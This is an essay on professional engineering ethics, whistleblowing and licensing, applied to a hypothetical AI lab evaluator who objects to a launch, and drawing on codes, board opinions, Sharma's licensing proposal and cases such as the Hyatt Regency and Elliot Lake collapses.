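Unger wrote "Guidelines for Engineers Dissenting on Ethical Grounds" in 1983, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. Whitbeck records that the IEEE Ethics Committee issued them in 1996 and a successor committee revised them in 2002. The IEEE later removed them from its website. *Steps of ethical dissent* (1998), a University of Notre Dame teaching exercise, lists ten steps and advises dissenters to get the problem fixed at the earliest step possible.

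Six of the guidelines cover conduct inside the organisation. *Ethical Dissent*, a page on the teaching site Computing Cases, applies them to Margaret Goodearl, who blew the whistle over computer chip testing at Hughes Aircraft.

1. **Establish a clear technical foundation.** Dissenters can seldom prove their point with mathematical certainty, but they should know the procedures and their exceptions in detail. Goodearl lacked the technical background, which weakened her case.
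2. **Keep the argument professional and impersonal.** It should concern the product or the procedure and avoid emotional outbursts. Hughes staff came to see Goodearl as a "disgruntled employee", and the label hurt her again in court.
3. **Catch problems early and argue at the lowest managerial level possible.** A company finds it much harder to change course once a product is late or it has announced a delivery date.
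4. **Make sure that the issue is important enough before taking a serious risk.** Someone who goes outside has probably ended a career at that company, even if the law protects the job.
5. **Use the organisation's procedures for resolving disputes, and help to set them up if none exist.** Employees should check what exists before they need it. Goodearl went to the personnel department, and her contact there passed the complaint straight to her supervisor.
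6. **Keep records.** The notebook in which Goodearl recorded her dealings was crucial in the court case, but whether she had reconstructed parts of it later became an issue.

The Hong Kong textbook adds a checklist for people about to go public, drawn partly from IEEE material. They should examine their motives, consider what they could lose, collect the evidence, protect their own interests and choose the right recipient. The checklist is prudent and gives much more useful advice on how to dissent than the codes do, but it doesn't settle when a dissenter must stop arguing inside the company.

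### An AI evaluator refused more testing

Unger described a call to the IEEE's ethics hotline from a software engineer at a hospital. The engineer's team was building the interface for a system that monitored intensive-care patients, and had fallen so far behind that it planned to cut testing. An evaluator at an AI lab could easily face the same problem, but the IEEE closed the hotline in 1997.

Suppose that ten working days before a launch, a new model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen in three of forty test conversations. The evaluator doesn't know why and asks for two more weeks of testing. The launch manager refuses, saying that the sample is small and the date is fixed. Online Ethics Center's *Strategies for Communicating Ethics for Engineers* (2021) suggests a useful intermediate step: before going over a manager's head, the engineer can ask the manager to bring someone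 more senior into the discussion. The rules then produce roughly this order:

| Step | What the evaluator does | Basis | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the danger to life and leaves out complaints about commercial haste | Case 61-10; IEEE guidelines 1, 2 and 4 | Dated memo with the results and their limits |
| 2 | Asks why the manager refused and what other teams are doing | Case 08-10 | The manager's written answer, or an email confirming a spoken one |
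| 3 | Asks the manager to involve someone more senior | Online Ethics Center; IEEE guideline 3 | Note of the request and reply |
| 4 | Uses any formal reporting channel, then goes to whoever can stop the launch | De George's third condition; IEEE guideline 5 | Copy of the complaint, with a date by which an answer is needed |
| 5 | Refuses to sign a statement that the model passed | Clause III.2.b, by analogy | Written refusal with reasons |
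| 6 | Notifies an outside authority if nobody inside will act | Clause II.1.a; Case 88-6 | Copy of exactly what was disclosed |

The evaluator should avoid threatening to call a regulator during the early steps, because the board condemned that in Case 08-10. At step 2, the evaluator may learn that a filter already blocks all three conversations, which may end the dispute.

If the evaluator's concern were only that the model gives poor tax advice, Case 82-5 would let the evaluator drop the matter at any point. When lives are in danger, De George and Case 88-6 differ at step 6. De George would require disclosure only if the evaluator also met his last two conditions. Case 88-6 would require it once the evaluator was reasonably certain that nobody inside would act and judged the danger probable. Three failures in forty may or may not be enough to support that judgment.

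### When a release comes before an answer

If each level of management takes three working days to reply, the evaluator will have heard from only three levels by launch day. The launch can happen before the internal process finishes, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

Case 08-10 shows that the view handles delay badly. Engineer A had already waited a month while hospitals received more respirators, and the board still wanted him to make further inquiries. Clause II.1.a may not apply in such a case, because a manager who keeps looking into a problem never formally overrules the engineer. Whitbeck describes two senior engineers at Northeast Utilities who met resistance from supervisors over safety violations at a nuclear reactor for 18 months before they went to the regulator. Taking concerns to the top of an organization doesn't guarantee a hearing either. According to Unger, three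 engineers on San Francisco's BART rail system took their concerns to its board of directors after managers had dismissed them. The directors rejected the concerns, the engineers soon lost their jobs, and later investigations fully confirmed their concerns.

Defenders of restraint can reply that an employee need not exhaust an internal route that cannot produce an answer before the harm occurs, because such a route is not really available. This is a sensible reading of De George's third condition, and it fits the "reasonably certain" standard of Case 88-6. Under this reading, the evaluator could ask for a decision by a fixed date and treat silence as a refusal. The evaluator could also contact several levels of management at once, although this departs from the IEEE's advice to keep an argument at the lowest level possible.

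The deadline matters more when a company cannot undo the release. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model the day after launch, so an internal complaint can still prevent most of the harm. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. An evaluator who learns of a grave danger shortly before the weights are published therefore has a much stronger case for notifying an outside authority while the internal complaint is still open.

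Even then, the evaluator should keep trying the internal route. A senior executive can postpone a launch with one message, whereas an outside agency may need weeks to understand the evidence and may lack the power to stop the release.

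## The view that the codes do not bind AI researchers, and the proposal to license them

The arguments for reporting a danger outside the company and for staying inside it both treat an AI evaluator as a kind of engineer. Some people reject this. They can accept that AI researchers have the moral duties everyone has, including some duty to warn people in danger, and still see no reason why a code that engineers wrote for themselves should add to those duties.

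A professional engineer accepts a licensing board's rules in return for a licence, and an IEEE member accepts a code on joining. Most AI researchers have done neither. Even if a state decided that training a model was engineering, most of these researchers would probably not need a licence, because of the industrial exemption for employees of manufacturers and similar firms.

AI research also differs from most engineering. A structural engineer who thinks a floor is too weak can compare it with the load the building code requires it to carry. An AI researcher often trains a model to find out what it will do, and no equivalent of the building code sets a limit on how many dangerous answers it may give in forty test conversations.

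In liability cases, American courts have likewise almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors, lawyers and engineers, according to The Texas Lawbook. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi finds little agreement on what special duties the people who build AI owe the public. For now, he favours strict liability, which makes defendants pay for harm even if they weren't careless. He would keep the professional malpractice standard for later, and for matters on which experts can't agree. These rules decide who pays after an accident, so they don't settle whether someone who foresees the accident must speak up. But they show that the law has not yet recognised a profession that could define such a duty.

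### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The fullest account of what AI development lacks comes from Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, was not writing about dissent. At least 84 public and private initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and a review had found them converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argued that principles which work in medicine may fail in AI because of four differences:

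1. **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and law and professional codes give them a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. In the private sector, companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.
2. **Professional history and norms.** The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and doctors revised their ethics after scandals. Nazi experiments on prisoners, for example, led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good practitioner does.
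3. **Methods for turning principles into practice.** Medicine has ethics committees, accreditation, peer review and a stock of precedents. AI developers have few methods that anyone has tested in commercial settings, and companies may drop ethical work when it costs too much.
4. **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the right to practise. The IEEE and the ACM have no sanction of that kind.

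The fourth difference concerns enforcement, and Luegenbiehl and Davis would reply that engineers' codes bind them even though the societies seldom enforce them. The first difference is more serious for anyone who wants to apply another profession's duty to AI researchers, because a doctor who defies a hospital does so for a particular patient, and AI researchers have no patients. But engineers have no patients either, and their codes put the public first even though they work for companies with shareholders. Engineering is therefore a closer comparison than medicine, and it suggests that commercial employees can, as a group, adopt a duty to the public.

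Mittelstadt also observes that no single person fully understands a large AI system and that people can rarely trace a problem to one team member. This complicates Davis's view that a duty to speak out comes from complicity in wrongdoing. A researcher who cleaned a small part of the training data may not know whether that work contributed to a harm, but an evaluator whose test results helped justify a release has a much more direct connection to any harm it causes.

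*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), by contrast, recommends medicine as the template for an AI developers' code because AI may affect society at least as much as medicine does. It adds that medical associations deliberately made their codes independent of national legislation, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a code must wait for a statute. But the size of AI's impact doesn't answer Mittelstadt's point about common aims, since a technology can have enormous effects without giving the people who build it a shared purpose.

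Mittelstadt did not conclude that developers may leave safety to others. He thought it unacceptable for the public to have to rely on developers' personal convictions, because incentives against whistleblowing discourage developers from acting on them. He recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. He also wanted ethicists to examine companies and business models, because the institutions that employ developers will always constrain them.

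### The licence exam for software engineers

American engineers have already tried to make software a licensed profession. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. From 2007, a consortium of NSPE, IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas licensing board promoted licensing, working with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams. The software engineering exam opened in 2013.

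Few people took the software engineering PE exam. NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings and 19 registrations for the sixth, in April 2018. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the software exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two consecutive sittings. Its directors voted in February 2018 to drop the software exam after April 2019.

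Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, told NSPE that few software graduates were taking even the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which candidates normally pass first. He added that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the field. IEEE-USA observed that many competent software engineers lacked the background for the fundamentals exam. It directed those who were prepared to the computer engineering exam, which covers software design, so software specialists can still become PEs.

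The episode shows that American software engineers saw little use for a licence that their employers did not require. It is weaker evidence about their ethical duties. NCEES had earlier dropped its aeronautical engineering exam too, and few people would conclude from that that aircraft designers need not report a cracked wing.

In Canada, by contrast, every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer" for people who meet its requirements, as NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) note in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*. But the provinces regulate the work itself differently, which the national body for their regulators has found troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. A Canadian lab could presumably avoid the title restriction by calling its staff research scientists.

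### The reply that the duty follows the work

At many labs, "research engineers" and "research scientists" train the same models. If Davis is right that people take on the engineers' code by claiming to be engineers, the research engineers have a duty to the public that the research scientists lack, although both know the same things and could cause the same harm. This is a reason to attach the duty to the work rather than the job title.

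*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) quotes the ACM describing its code as a guide for all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". That description covers AI researchers. But a professional society can't impose duties on non-members just by announcing them, so they would have to find the ACM's reasons convincing.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied a related idea in a coal mining case. Engineer A did all the structural calculations for a company that designed and built conveyors and preparation plants. He learned that field staff were changing his designs after his final review, and that three managers without engineering degrees had been making structural decisions, such as beam sizes, without consulting him. He had no authority over them. State law did not require him to sign or seal the drawings, and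 the federal mine safety agency seemed to take little interest in above-ground structures unless there was an accident.

The board accepted that the managers might have had good reasons for some of the changes, but held that Engineer A still had to pursue his concerns inside the company and, if that failed, take them to local, state or federal officials. The absence of a seal made no difference, because the drawings were his "professional work product". An AI evaluator is in a similar position if managers soften the wording of the evaluator's finished test report or change the threshold at which a model fails.

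The analogy is limited because Engineer A held a PE licence. He was also the "engineer-in-charge", a named person the state required the firm to have before it could practise engineering, and the board relied on that role when it called him accountable for the design. The ruling shows that a licensed engineer's duty extends to unsealed work, but leaves open whether unlicensed people have the same duty. The closest parallel to AI researchers may be the managers, who were making engineering decisions without being engineers. The board did not consider what the managers owed the public.

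An earlier case, which the board cited in the mining opinion, supports the reply better. An engineer designed and built a barn on his own land and sold the property four years later. The new owner extended the barn and, with the town's approval, removed parts of the columns and footings that supported the roof. The engineer feared that heavy snow would make the barn collapse and told the town supervisor, who did nothing. The board thought he should also have warned the owner, put his concerns in writing and, if the town still failed to act, gone to county or state building officials. He had no client or employer in the matter by then. His duty most naturally came from having designed the barn and knowing what kept it standing. Researchers who have left a lab may know as much about the model they trained there.

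NSPE's board has since issued an opinion on AI, but it concerns engineers who use AI tools, not people who build models. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), an environmental engineer used one AI tool to draft a report on a contaminant and another to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found that they omitted safety features that local regulations required. The board faulted the engineer for failing to supervise the drafting tool and for uploading the client's private information without permission. The board added that AI might raise other ethical considerations in engineering research, but did not discuss them.

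The opinion places all responsibility for the defective plans on the engineer who used the tool. Someone who thinks the codes don't bind AI developers could take this as support, since the profession can already hold that engineer responsible. But this protects the public only if a competent engineer checks the model's output before anyone relies on it. Nobody checks the answer when a member of the public asks a chatbot which medicines are safe to combine.

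### Sharma's proposal for an AI engineering licence

A legislature could end the argument about scope by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes this in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Her premise is that AI causes harm largely because engineers either don't know how to build better systems or have orders not to.

Sharma would require a licence of anyone who builds commercial AI products. She would exempt research labs and open-source projects, reasoning that physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. The licensing board would draw the exact boundary. She is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering, but leaves open whether compiling training data or testing models does. This gap matters for dissent because evaluators are among the people most likely to find a danger before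 release, and under some versions of the scheme they would have no licence to protect them.

The board would be federal, because AI products cross state borders, and would include members of the public as well as AI engineers. It would set the requirements for entering the profession. The board and the professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards, which Sharma wants to be far more detailed than the ACM's code. Her model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the psychiatrists' reference book. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research for it, testing draft criteria in the field and taking public comments.

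Colleagues and members of the public could report a licensed engineer to a disciplinary tribunal. Penalties would range from fines, compulsory training and probation to suspension or loss of the licence. People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice. Sharma suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, might enforce the standards in case engineers proved reluctant to punish one another.

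She expects these risks to strengthen engineers' position against their employers. A hospital can't order a physician to see twice as many patients a day if that would make the care negligent. Likewise, she argues, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to publish them. The employer would also have a financial reason to back down, since it would probably pay for the engineers' malpractice insurance and would face liability itself. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, Sharma wrote that a licensed engineer would have "the trump card on development decisions".

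How much a license would help an engineer refuse depends on the profession's standards. A physician can refuse because doctors broadly agree on what negligent care looks like. An evaluator whose model gave dangerous answers in three of forty test conversations could refuse to approve it on the same basis only if a standard prohibited releasing such a model. Sharma also wants courts to judge engineers by the customary practice of their profession, which allows for minority opinions if responsible experts support them. This would protect an evaluator who refused to approve the model, but it would equally protect a colleague from a more permissive school of thought who approved it.

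A licence would also make silence riskier. If the standards included something like clause II.1.a and the board enforced it, an AI engineer who failed to report a danger could lose the right to work.

Other proposals regulate fewer people, or choose them differently. NiFhaolain and colleagues would have the law require an "AI Architect" to approve certain systems during development and before deployment. Only the architect would need professional registration, and the architect's statutory duties would take precedence over duties to the employer, as they do for a company's in-house solicitor. Attempting to dismiss an architect for carrying out those duties could count as wrongful dismissal. This protection is clearer than Sharma's, but it covers one person, and everyone else in the lab would have to persuade the architect. An article in the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, suggests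 regulating "AI professionals" by what they do rather than by job title or degree, as Britain does in financial services. One aim is for junior staff to feel able to question their superiors, as junior lawyers are encouraged to do.

### Doubts about the licence

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) expressed "mixed feelings" about Sharma's proposal, which she had circulated before the journal published it. He wrote of licensing software engineers, "I can see the appeal, but it never seemed feasible", and was not sure that this had changed. He did not elaborate, but one reader argued that licensing suits slow-moving fields with settled practices, and that in a faster-moving field it would mean testing people on skills the industry had abandoned. Another asked how a national licence could reduce a risk of human extinction if other countries did not require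 one.

Sharma answered the general objection, without naming Schneier, in an interview with Fordham. She said critics often told her that an industry with libertarian leanings would never accept licensing. She replied that American doctors had also resisted it, and had lobbied for it only after a wave of lawsuits. She expects AI companies to face either strong legislation, which she thinks unlikely, or a similar wave of lawsuits once the public turns against them.

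Most people who could take the failed software exam had no need to pass it, whereas Sharma's licence would be compulsory. The 81 candidates are therefore not good evidence that her scheme would fail. They are evidence that engineers won't create the profession voluntarily, so her scheme depends on Congress or state legislatures acting first.

Choi is sceptical because the field lacks agreed standards. He argued in Lawfare that a standard of reasonable care works less well where opinion is deeply divided. Sharma thinks the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would force its members to develop them. She points to existing practices such as testing training data for bias and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Those practices might support a rule that a company must test a model before release. But they don't establish how bad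 the results must be to stop the release, which is usually what a dissenter and a manager disagree about.

Licensing boards can also serve their own members by keeping competitors out. Sharma concedes that this has happened in medicine, and that medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. Her remedies are more public funding, antitrust enforcement, and a board split equally between practising and non-practising members. They seem reasonable, but they require the government to regulate AI better than it has often regulated medicine.

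The exemption for research is a larger problem for the dissenters of 2026. Most of Sharma's examples involve products already on sale, such as chatbots that encouraged self-harm and facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger fear more capable systems, which might cause harm while a company is still testing them or using them internally. A researcher who objected at that stage might fall outside the scheme.

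### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Some reformers would accept a pledge instead of a licence. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath", which young AI engineers would swear much as medical students do at their white coat ceremony. Pledges and codes that are not backed by a licence can work only by influencing the people who read them, and one experiment has tested whether the ACM's code does so.

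McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then chose between two courses of action, or "unsure", in 11 situations involving, for example, collecting users' data, copying code or a responsibility to report.

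The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result held when the researchers left out the two students in the code group who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, against 59 percent of the others, and a study this size can't distinguish such a gap from chance. The experiment measured what people said they would do after reading the code once. It did not test a code that people had studied for years and could lose their livelihood for breaking. McNamara and colleagues note that several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, although others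 found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code did not by itself reduce misconduct, though a code could help if an organisation built it into its culture and enforced it.

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2018 experiment. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still relied on it to claim that ethical guidelines do little to change developers' decisions.

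The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes do. One situation in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned the scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of those nineteen was willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Another possible explanation is that students who already cared about ethics were more likely to have followed the news. Volkswagen's own software engineers had objected to their managers about the cheating software, but they did not take their concerns to the authorities.

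## What licensing boards and engineering societies have punished or defended

Part of the case for licensing AI engineers is that an engineer who hides a danger could lose the right to practise. Licensing boards' rules already allow that penalty for civil and structural engineers. But after two of the best-documented building disasters in North America, engineers were charged with careless work and with giving assurances about structures they had not properly checked, not with failing to warn.

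### The duty to warn in licensing rules

NCEES, the council that runs the American licensing exams, also drafts rules of conduct that states can adopt or adapt. Its *Model Rules* (2022) require licence holders to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" when someone overrules their professional judgment and the health, safety or welfare of the public is in danger. This is close to the NSPE's clause II.1.a, but "welfare" covers more than life or property. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* contains almost the same rule. New Mexico's version, in the New Mexico Register's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2022), also covers property.

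Licence holders must also tell the board if they have reason to believe that any person or firm has broken a law or rule on the practice of engineering. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects gives them 90 days. This duty would seldom apply to AI, because no law on the practice of engineering governs how a company trains or releases a language model.

Texas and Ontario have moved further from the NSPE's wording. The Texas rule in the table is from the current rulebook of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The Ontario rule is part of Regulation 941, which Professional Engineers Ontario, the province's licensing board, reproduces in *Professional Misconduct*.

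| Rule | When the duty applies | What the engineer must do |
|---|---|---|
| NCEES | Someone has overruled the engineer's judgment and the public is in danger | Notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
| Texas | An engineering decision or practice might endanger the public | Notify the parties involved first; if a risk remains, report wrongdoing to the board or to civil or criminal authorities |
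| Ontario | The engineer believes that a situation may endanger the public | Act to correct the situation or report it |

The Texas rule fixes the order of steps that the Board of Ethical Review has had to work out in its opinions. Its second step only requires the engineer to report fraud, gross negligence, incompetence, misconduct, or unethical or illegal conduct, which are faults in people rather than hazards in products. If a competent manager listens to an engineer's warning, weighs it honestly and decides to go ahead, the engineer may still think the product is dangerous. It is hard to say which of those faults the engineer would then report, though a broad reading of "unethical" might cover the manager's decision.

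Ontario's rule is the strictest of the three. It counts silence as professional misconduct even if nobody has overruled the engineer and the danger is only possible. But it doesn't name a recipient for the report, so an engineer who told only the owner of an unsafe building could argue that this was enough. When a "non-technical authority" overrules an engineer who is responsible for the technical adequacy of the work, a separate item requires the engineer only to explain the likely consequences clearly to their employer. A research director with a doctorate in machine learning would presumably not count as a non-technical authority.

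Regulation 941 also shows that a code of ethics has little force without a licensing rule behind it. Under the regulation, an act that breaches only the code is not professional misconduct. The licensing board can discipline an engineer for silence because the regulation lists silence as a separate form of misconduct.

Licensing rules also cover confidentiality and retaliation. NCEES lets licence holders reveal an employer's information without consent only where the law or the rules authorise or require it. Texas explicitly lets engineers reveal a confidence if keeping it would threaten public health, safety or welfare. It also forbids licensed engineers to retaliate against anyone who tries in good faith to report wrongdoing. Under such a rule, the Boilco supervisor, himself a PE, could have put his licence at risk by firing the engineer who had questioned the new valves. The board could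 not discipline an unlicensed chief executive who did the same.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E., as well as the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

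The original design hung the fourth-floor and second-floor walkways from the same steel rods, so neither walkway carried the other. Havens Steel, the fabricator, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one holding up the fourth-floor walkway and the other hanging the second-floor walkway from it. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor walkway's connections, which already fell short of the city's building code. Those connections failed about a year after the hotel was finished.

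Duncan had assured an architect who asked about the change that the new arrangement was sound, although he had not done the calculations needed to know. When a technician at his own firm asked about the strength of the rods and the switch from one set to two, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

The firm had another chance to find the mistake when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised the owner's representative that he would personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but then reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory.

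The state found Duncan guilty of gross negligence over a structural drawing and his failure to review Havens' drawings. It also found him guilty of misconduct for telling the architects that a connection was safe when he did not know whether it was. The state held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures because he had put his seal on the drawings. It also found Gillum grossly negligent for sealing one drawing without making sure anyone had reviewed it, and guilty of misconduct for not carrying out the atrium review he had promised.

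None of these findings depended on either man knowing that the walkways were dangerous. A duty to report known dangers would not have covered them, since they had not done the work that would have revealed this one. The state's definition of gross negligence, "conscious indifference to a professional duty", covers people who avoid finding out. If a duty to warn for AI labs covers only dangers that staff know about, a company can reduce the number of warnings by testing less.

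The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because the breach was complete once the faulty design went into the building with their approval. The engineers could not defend themselves by citing the custom of leaving such connections to the steel fabricator, because Missouri's statute made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole project.

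The board could not discipline Havens' employees, even though their company had proposed the fatal change, because Missouri's industrial exemption covered engineers and laymen who worked for a steel fabricator. The court accepted this because a licensed engineer was still responsible for the result. Staff at AI labs are in roughly the same position as the fabricator's employees, except that no licensed engineer is responsible for what they produce. A lab employee who certifies that a team has tested a whole model when it has tested only part gives the same kind of false assurance as Gillum did, but has no licence for a board to revoke.

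### The Algo Centre Mall

The rooftop car park of the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, northern Ontario, leaked from the start, and salty water ran down onto the steel frame for 33 years. On 23 June 2012 a corroded weld gave way and part of the roof fell through the mall, killing two people.

Ten weeks earlier, Robert Wood had inspected the building for the mall's management. Wood was president of the engineering firm M.R. Wright and Associates, but the licensing board had suspended his licence the previous November because he had not taken the examinations it ordered after an earlier misconduct case about a bridge. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Engineering licensing body clarifies use of the term "engineer"* (2016) reports that the board revoked his licence in November 2012 over a matter unrelated to the mall.

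Gregory Saunders, the licensed engineer responsible for the firm's work, co-signed Wood's letter and report. The letter raised no structural concerns about the weight of new waterproofing, and the report described the beams as "structurally sound". Saunders had never visited the mall. He had met Wood, looked at his photographs and accepted his description of the inspection, which turned out to be false. He did not ask for field notes or search his own firm's records for earlier reports on the building. He knew Wood had not taken the examinations.

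*Decision and Reasons* (2016), published in the licensing board's magazine, *Engineering Dimensions*, lists seven allegations against Saunders, which concerned signing opinions he had not prepared or checked, leaving off his seal and helping an unlicensed person to practise. He pleaded guilty in part, including to negligence. A discipline panel suspended his licence for seven months, fined him $2,000 and reprimanded him. It also fined the firm $5,000, the legal maximum, but the firm had closed and would have to pay only if it applied to practise again.

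Ontario punishes engineers who fail to act on a situation that they believe may be dangerous. That rule was in force throughout, but no allegation against Saunders relied on it. His offence was giving other people a reason to believe Wood. He seems to have believed Wood himself, so it was probably correct not to use the rule against him.

The engineers who came before him are a better test of the rule. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Bélanger found that engineers and architects had visited, examined or reported on the mall some 30 times. Peter Doody, a lawyer who had worked on the inquiry, summarised its findings for the province's engineers in *Remarks from Peter Doody to the AGM of Professional Engineers Ontario* (Doody, 2015). He told them that no report had explicitly warned what would happen to the steel if the owners did nothing. The owners never carried out the engineers' recommendations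 on structural integrity and waterproofing. One engineer or firm had amended a report to make it more palatable to the owner. Some inspections were superficial, so the engineers who did them may have seen no danger to report, but others had seen the leaks and described them in polite terms.

Doody also listed gaps in the law. No one was required to send public officials a report that found a building unsafe, and no rule clearly stopped engineers from altering a draft because a client asked. The province already treated failure to "correct or report" a danger as misconduct, but this general duty left each engineer to decide whether a danger was serious enough to report and whom to tell. An engineer who had told the client could feel that the matter was closed.

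Bélanger's recommendations would have removed most of that discretion:

- An engineer who found that a building fell below a minimum standard would have to send a copy of the report to the municipality's chief building official.
- The official would then have to order repairs, close the building or decide to make no order, and record the decision in writing.
- The reports and decisions would go on a public register, where anyone could look up a building.
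- The licensing board would direct engineers not to change a report, or a draft of one, merely because the client wanted it changed.

When the rules require engineers to report unsafe buildings to the authorities, doing so is routine, and an engineer doesn't have to become a whistleblower. A similar rule for AI could require evaluators to send a regulator any result above a fixed danger threshold, whatever their managers thought of it. People would first have to agree on the threshold, which is easier for buildings than for language models.

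Reform was slow. In April 2015, almost three years after the collapse, Doody complained that little had changed, noting that the licensing board still had not clearly told engineers to refuse a client's request to alter a draft. By March 2018, Professional Engineers Ontario's *GLP Notes 17.0* (2018) described new legislation to strengthen the act that governs the profession.

### What boards punish in an ordinary year

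Disasters produce unusual cases, so a licensing board's routine work is a useful check. Ellis (2025), in *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, categorized 144 disciplinary actions that New York State took against engineers between 2016 and 2025. Ellis, a licensed engineer, wrote the review for a company that sells ethics courses, so the count is unofficial and the categories are Ellis's own.

| Type of case | Number | Share |
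|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional practice, such as splitting fees or missing compulsory training | 74 | 51% |
| Criminal convictions, such as drunk driving, theft or fraud | 39 | 27% |
| Negligence, such as errors in filings or failure to review plans | 23 | 16% |
| Dishonesty, such as falsified records | 6 | 4% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

There is no separate category for failing to warn. Such a case could be counted as unprofessional practice or negligence, but none of the typical cases Ellis describes involves an engineer who kept quiet about a danger. One engineer surrendered a licence for not complying with continuing education rules. Another filed 31 forms containing materially false statements with New York City's buildings department and received a partly suspended penalty, probation and a $2,500 fine.

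This is only one state, and boards elsewhere may punish silence, but there is good reason to expect such cases to be rare. Boards depend heavily on complaints, and a person who doesn't know about a danger cannot complain that an engineer concealed it. Dangers usually come to light when something breaks, and by then a board can more easily bring a charge based on the drawings and signatures. To prove silence under Ontario's rule, a board would also have to show what the engineer believed at the time. NCEES's procedure gives the accused a hearing with the right to call and cross-examine witnesses. An engineer who wrote nothing down would be hard to convict, which unfortunately gives engineers an incentive not to keep the records that the profession tells dissenters to keep.

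So the threat of losing a licence works well to deter engineers from signing false statements, but poorly to make them report dangers. If legislators licensed AI engineers under the same rules, the requirements for signed statements about a company's testing would probably be the easiest to enforce. An evaluator would have a strong professional reason to refuse to sign a misleading statement, but little to fear from the board for staying silent about a danger they noticed outside the statement's scope.

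### When a board fined a critic

At least one licensing board has punished someone for speaking about public safety. Mats Järlström, who trained as an electrical engineer in Sweden, argued publicly that Oregon's formula for timing yellow traffic lights was wrong. He sent his analysis to officials, including the state's licensing board, and described himself as an engineer. He had no Oregon licence, and the board fined him $500 for practising without one. He sued, and in December 2018 a federal judge ruled that the state's restriction on calling oneself an engineer violated free speech rights.

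The ruling makes a repeat less likely, but a hostile employer could still use the licensing rules against a dissenter. NCEES forbids licence holders to criticise other licence holders' work "indiscriminately" or to harm their reputations maliciously or falsely. A careful dissenter should be able to follow both rules, but the Board of Ethical Review's objections to Engineer T's mocking video about a bridge suggest how a less careful one might break them.

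### What IEEE did for engineers whom employers fired

Engineering societies have sometimes taken a dissenter's side. IEEE's most ambitious attempt to do so came after BART, the San Francisco rail system, fired three engineers in March 1972. Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder and Holger Hjortsvang had doubted whether BART had tested its automatic train controls properly. That October, weeks after the system opened, a train failed to stop at Fremont station, ran off the end of the track and injured several people.

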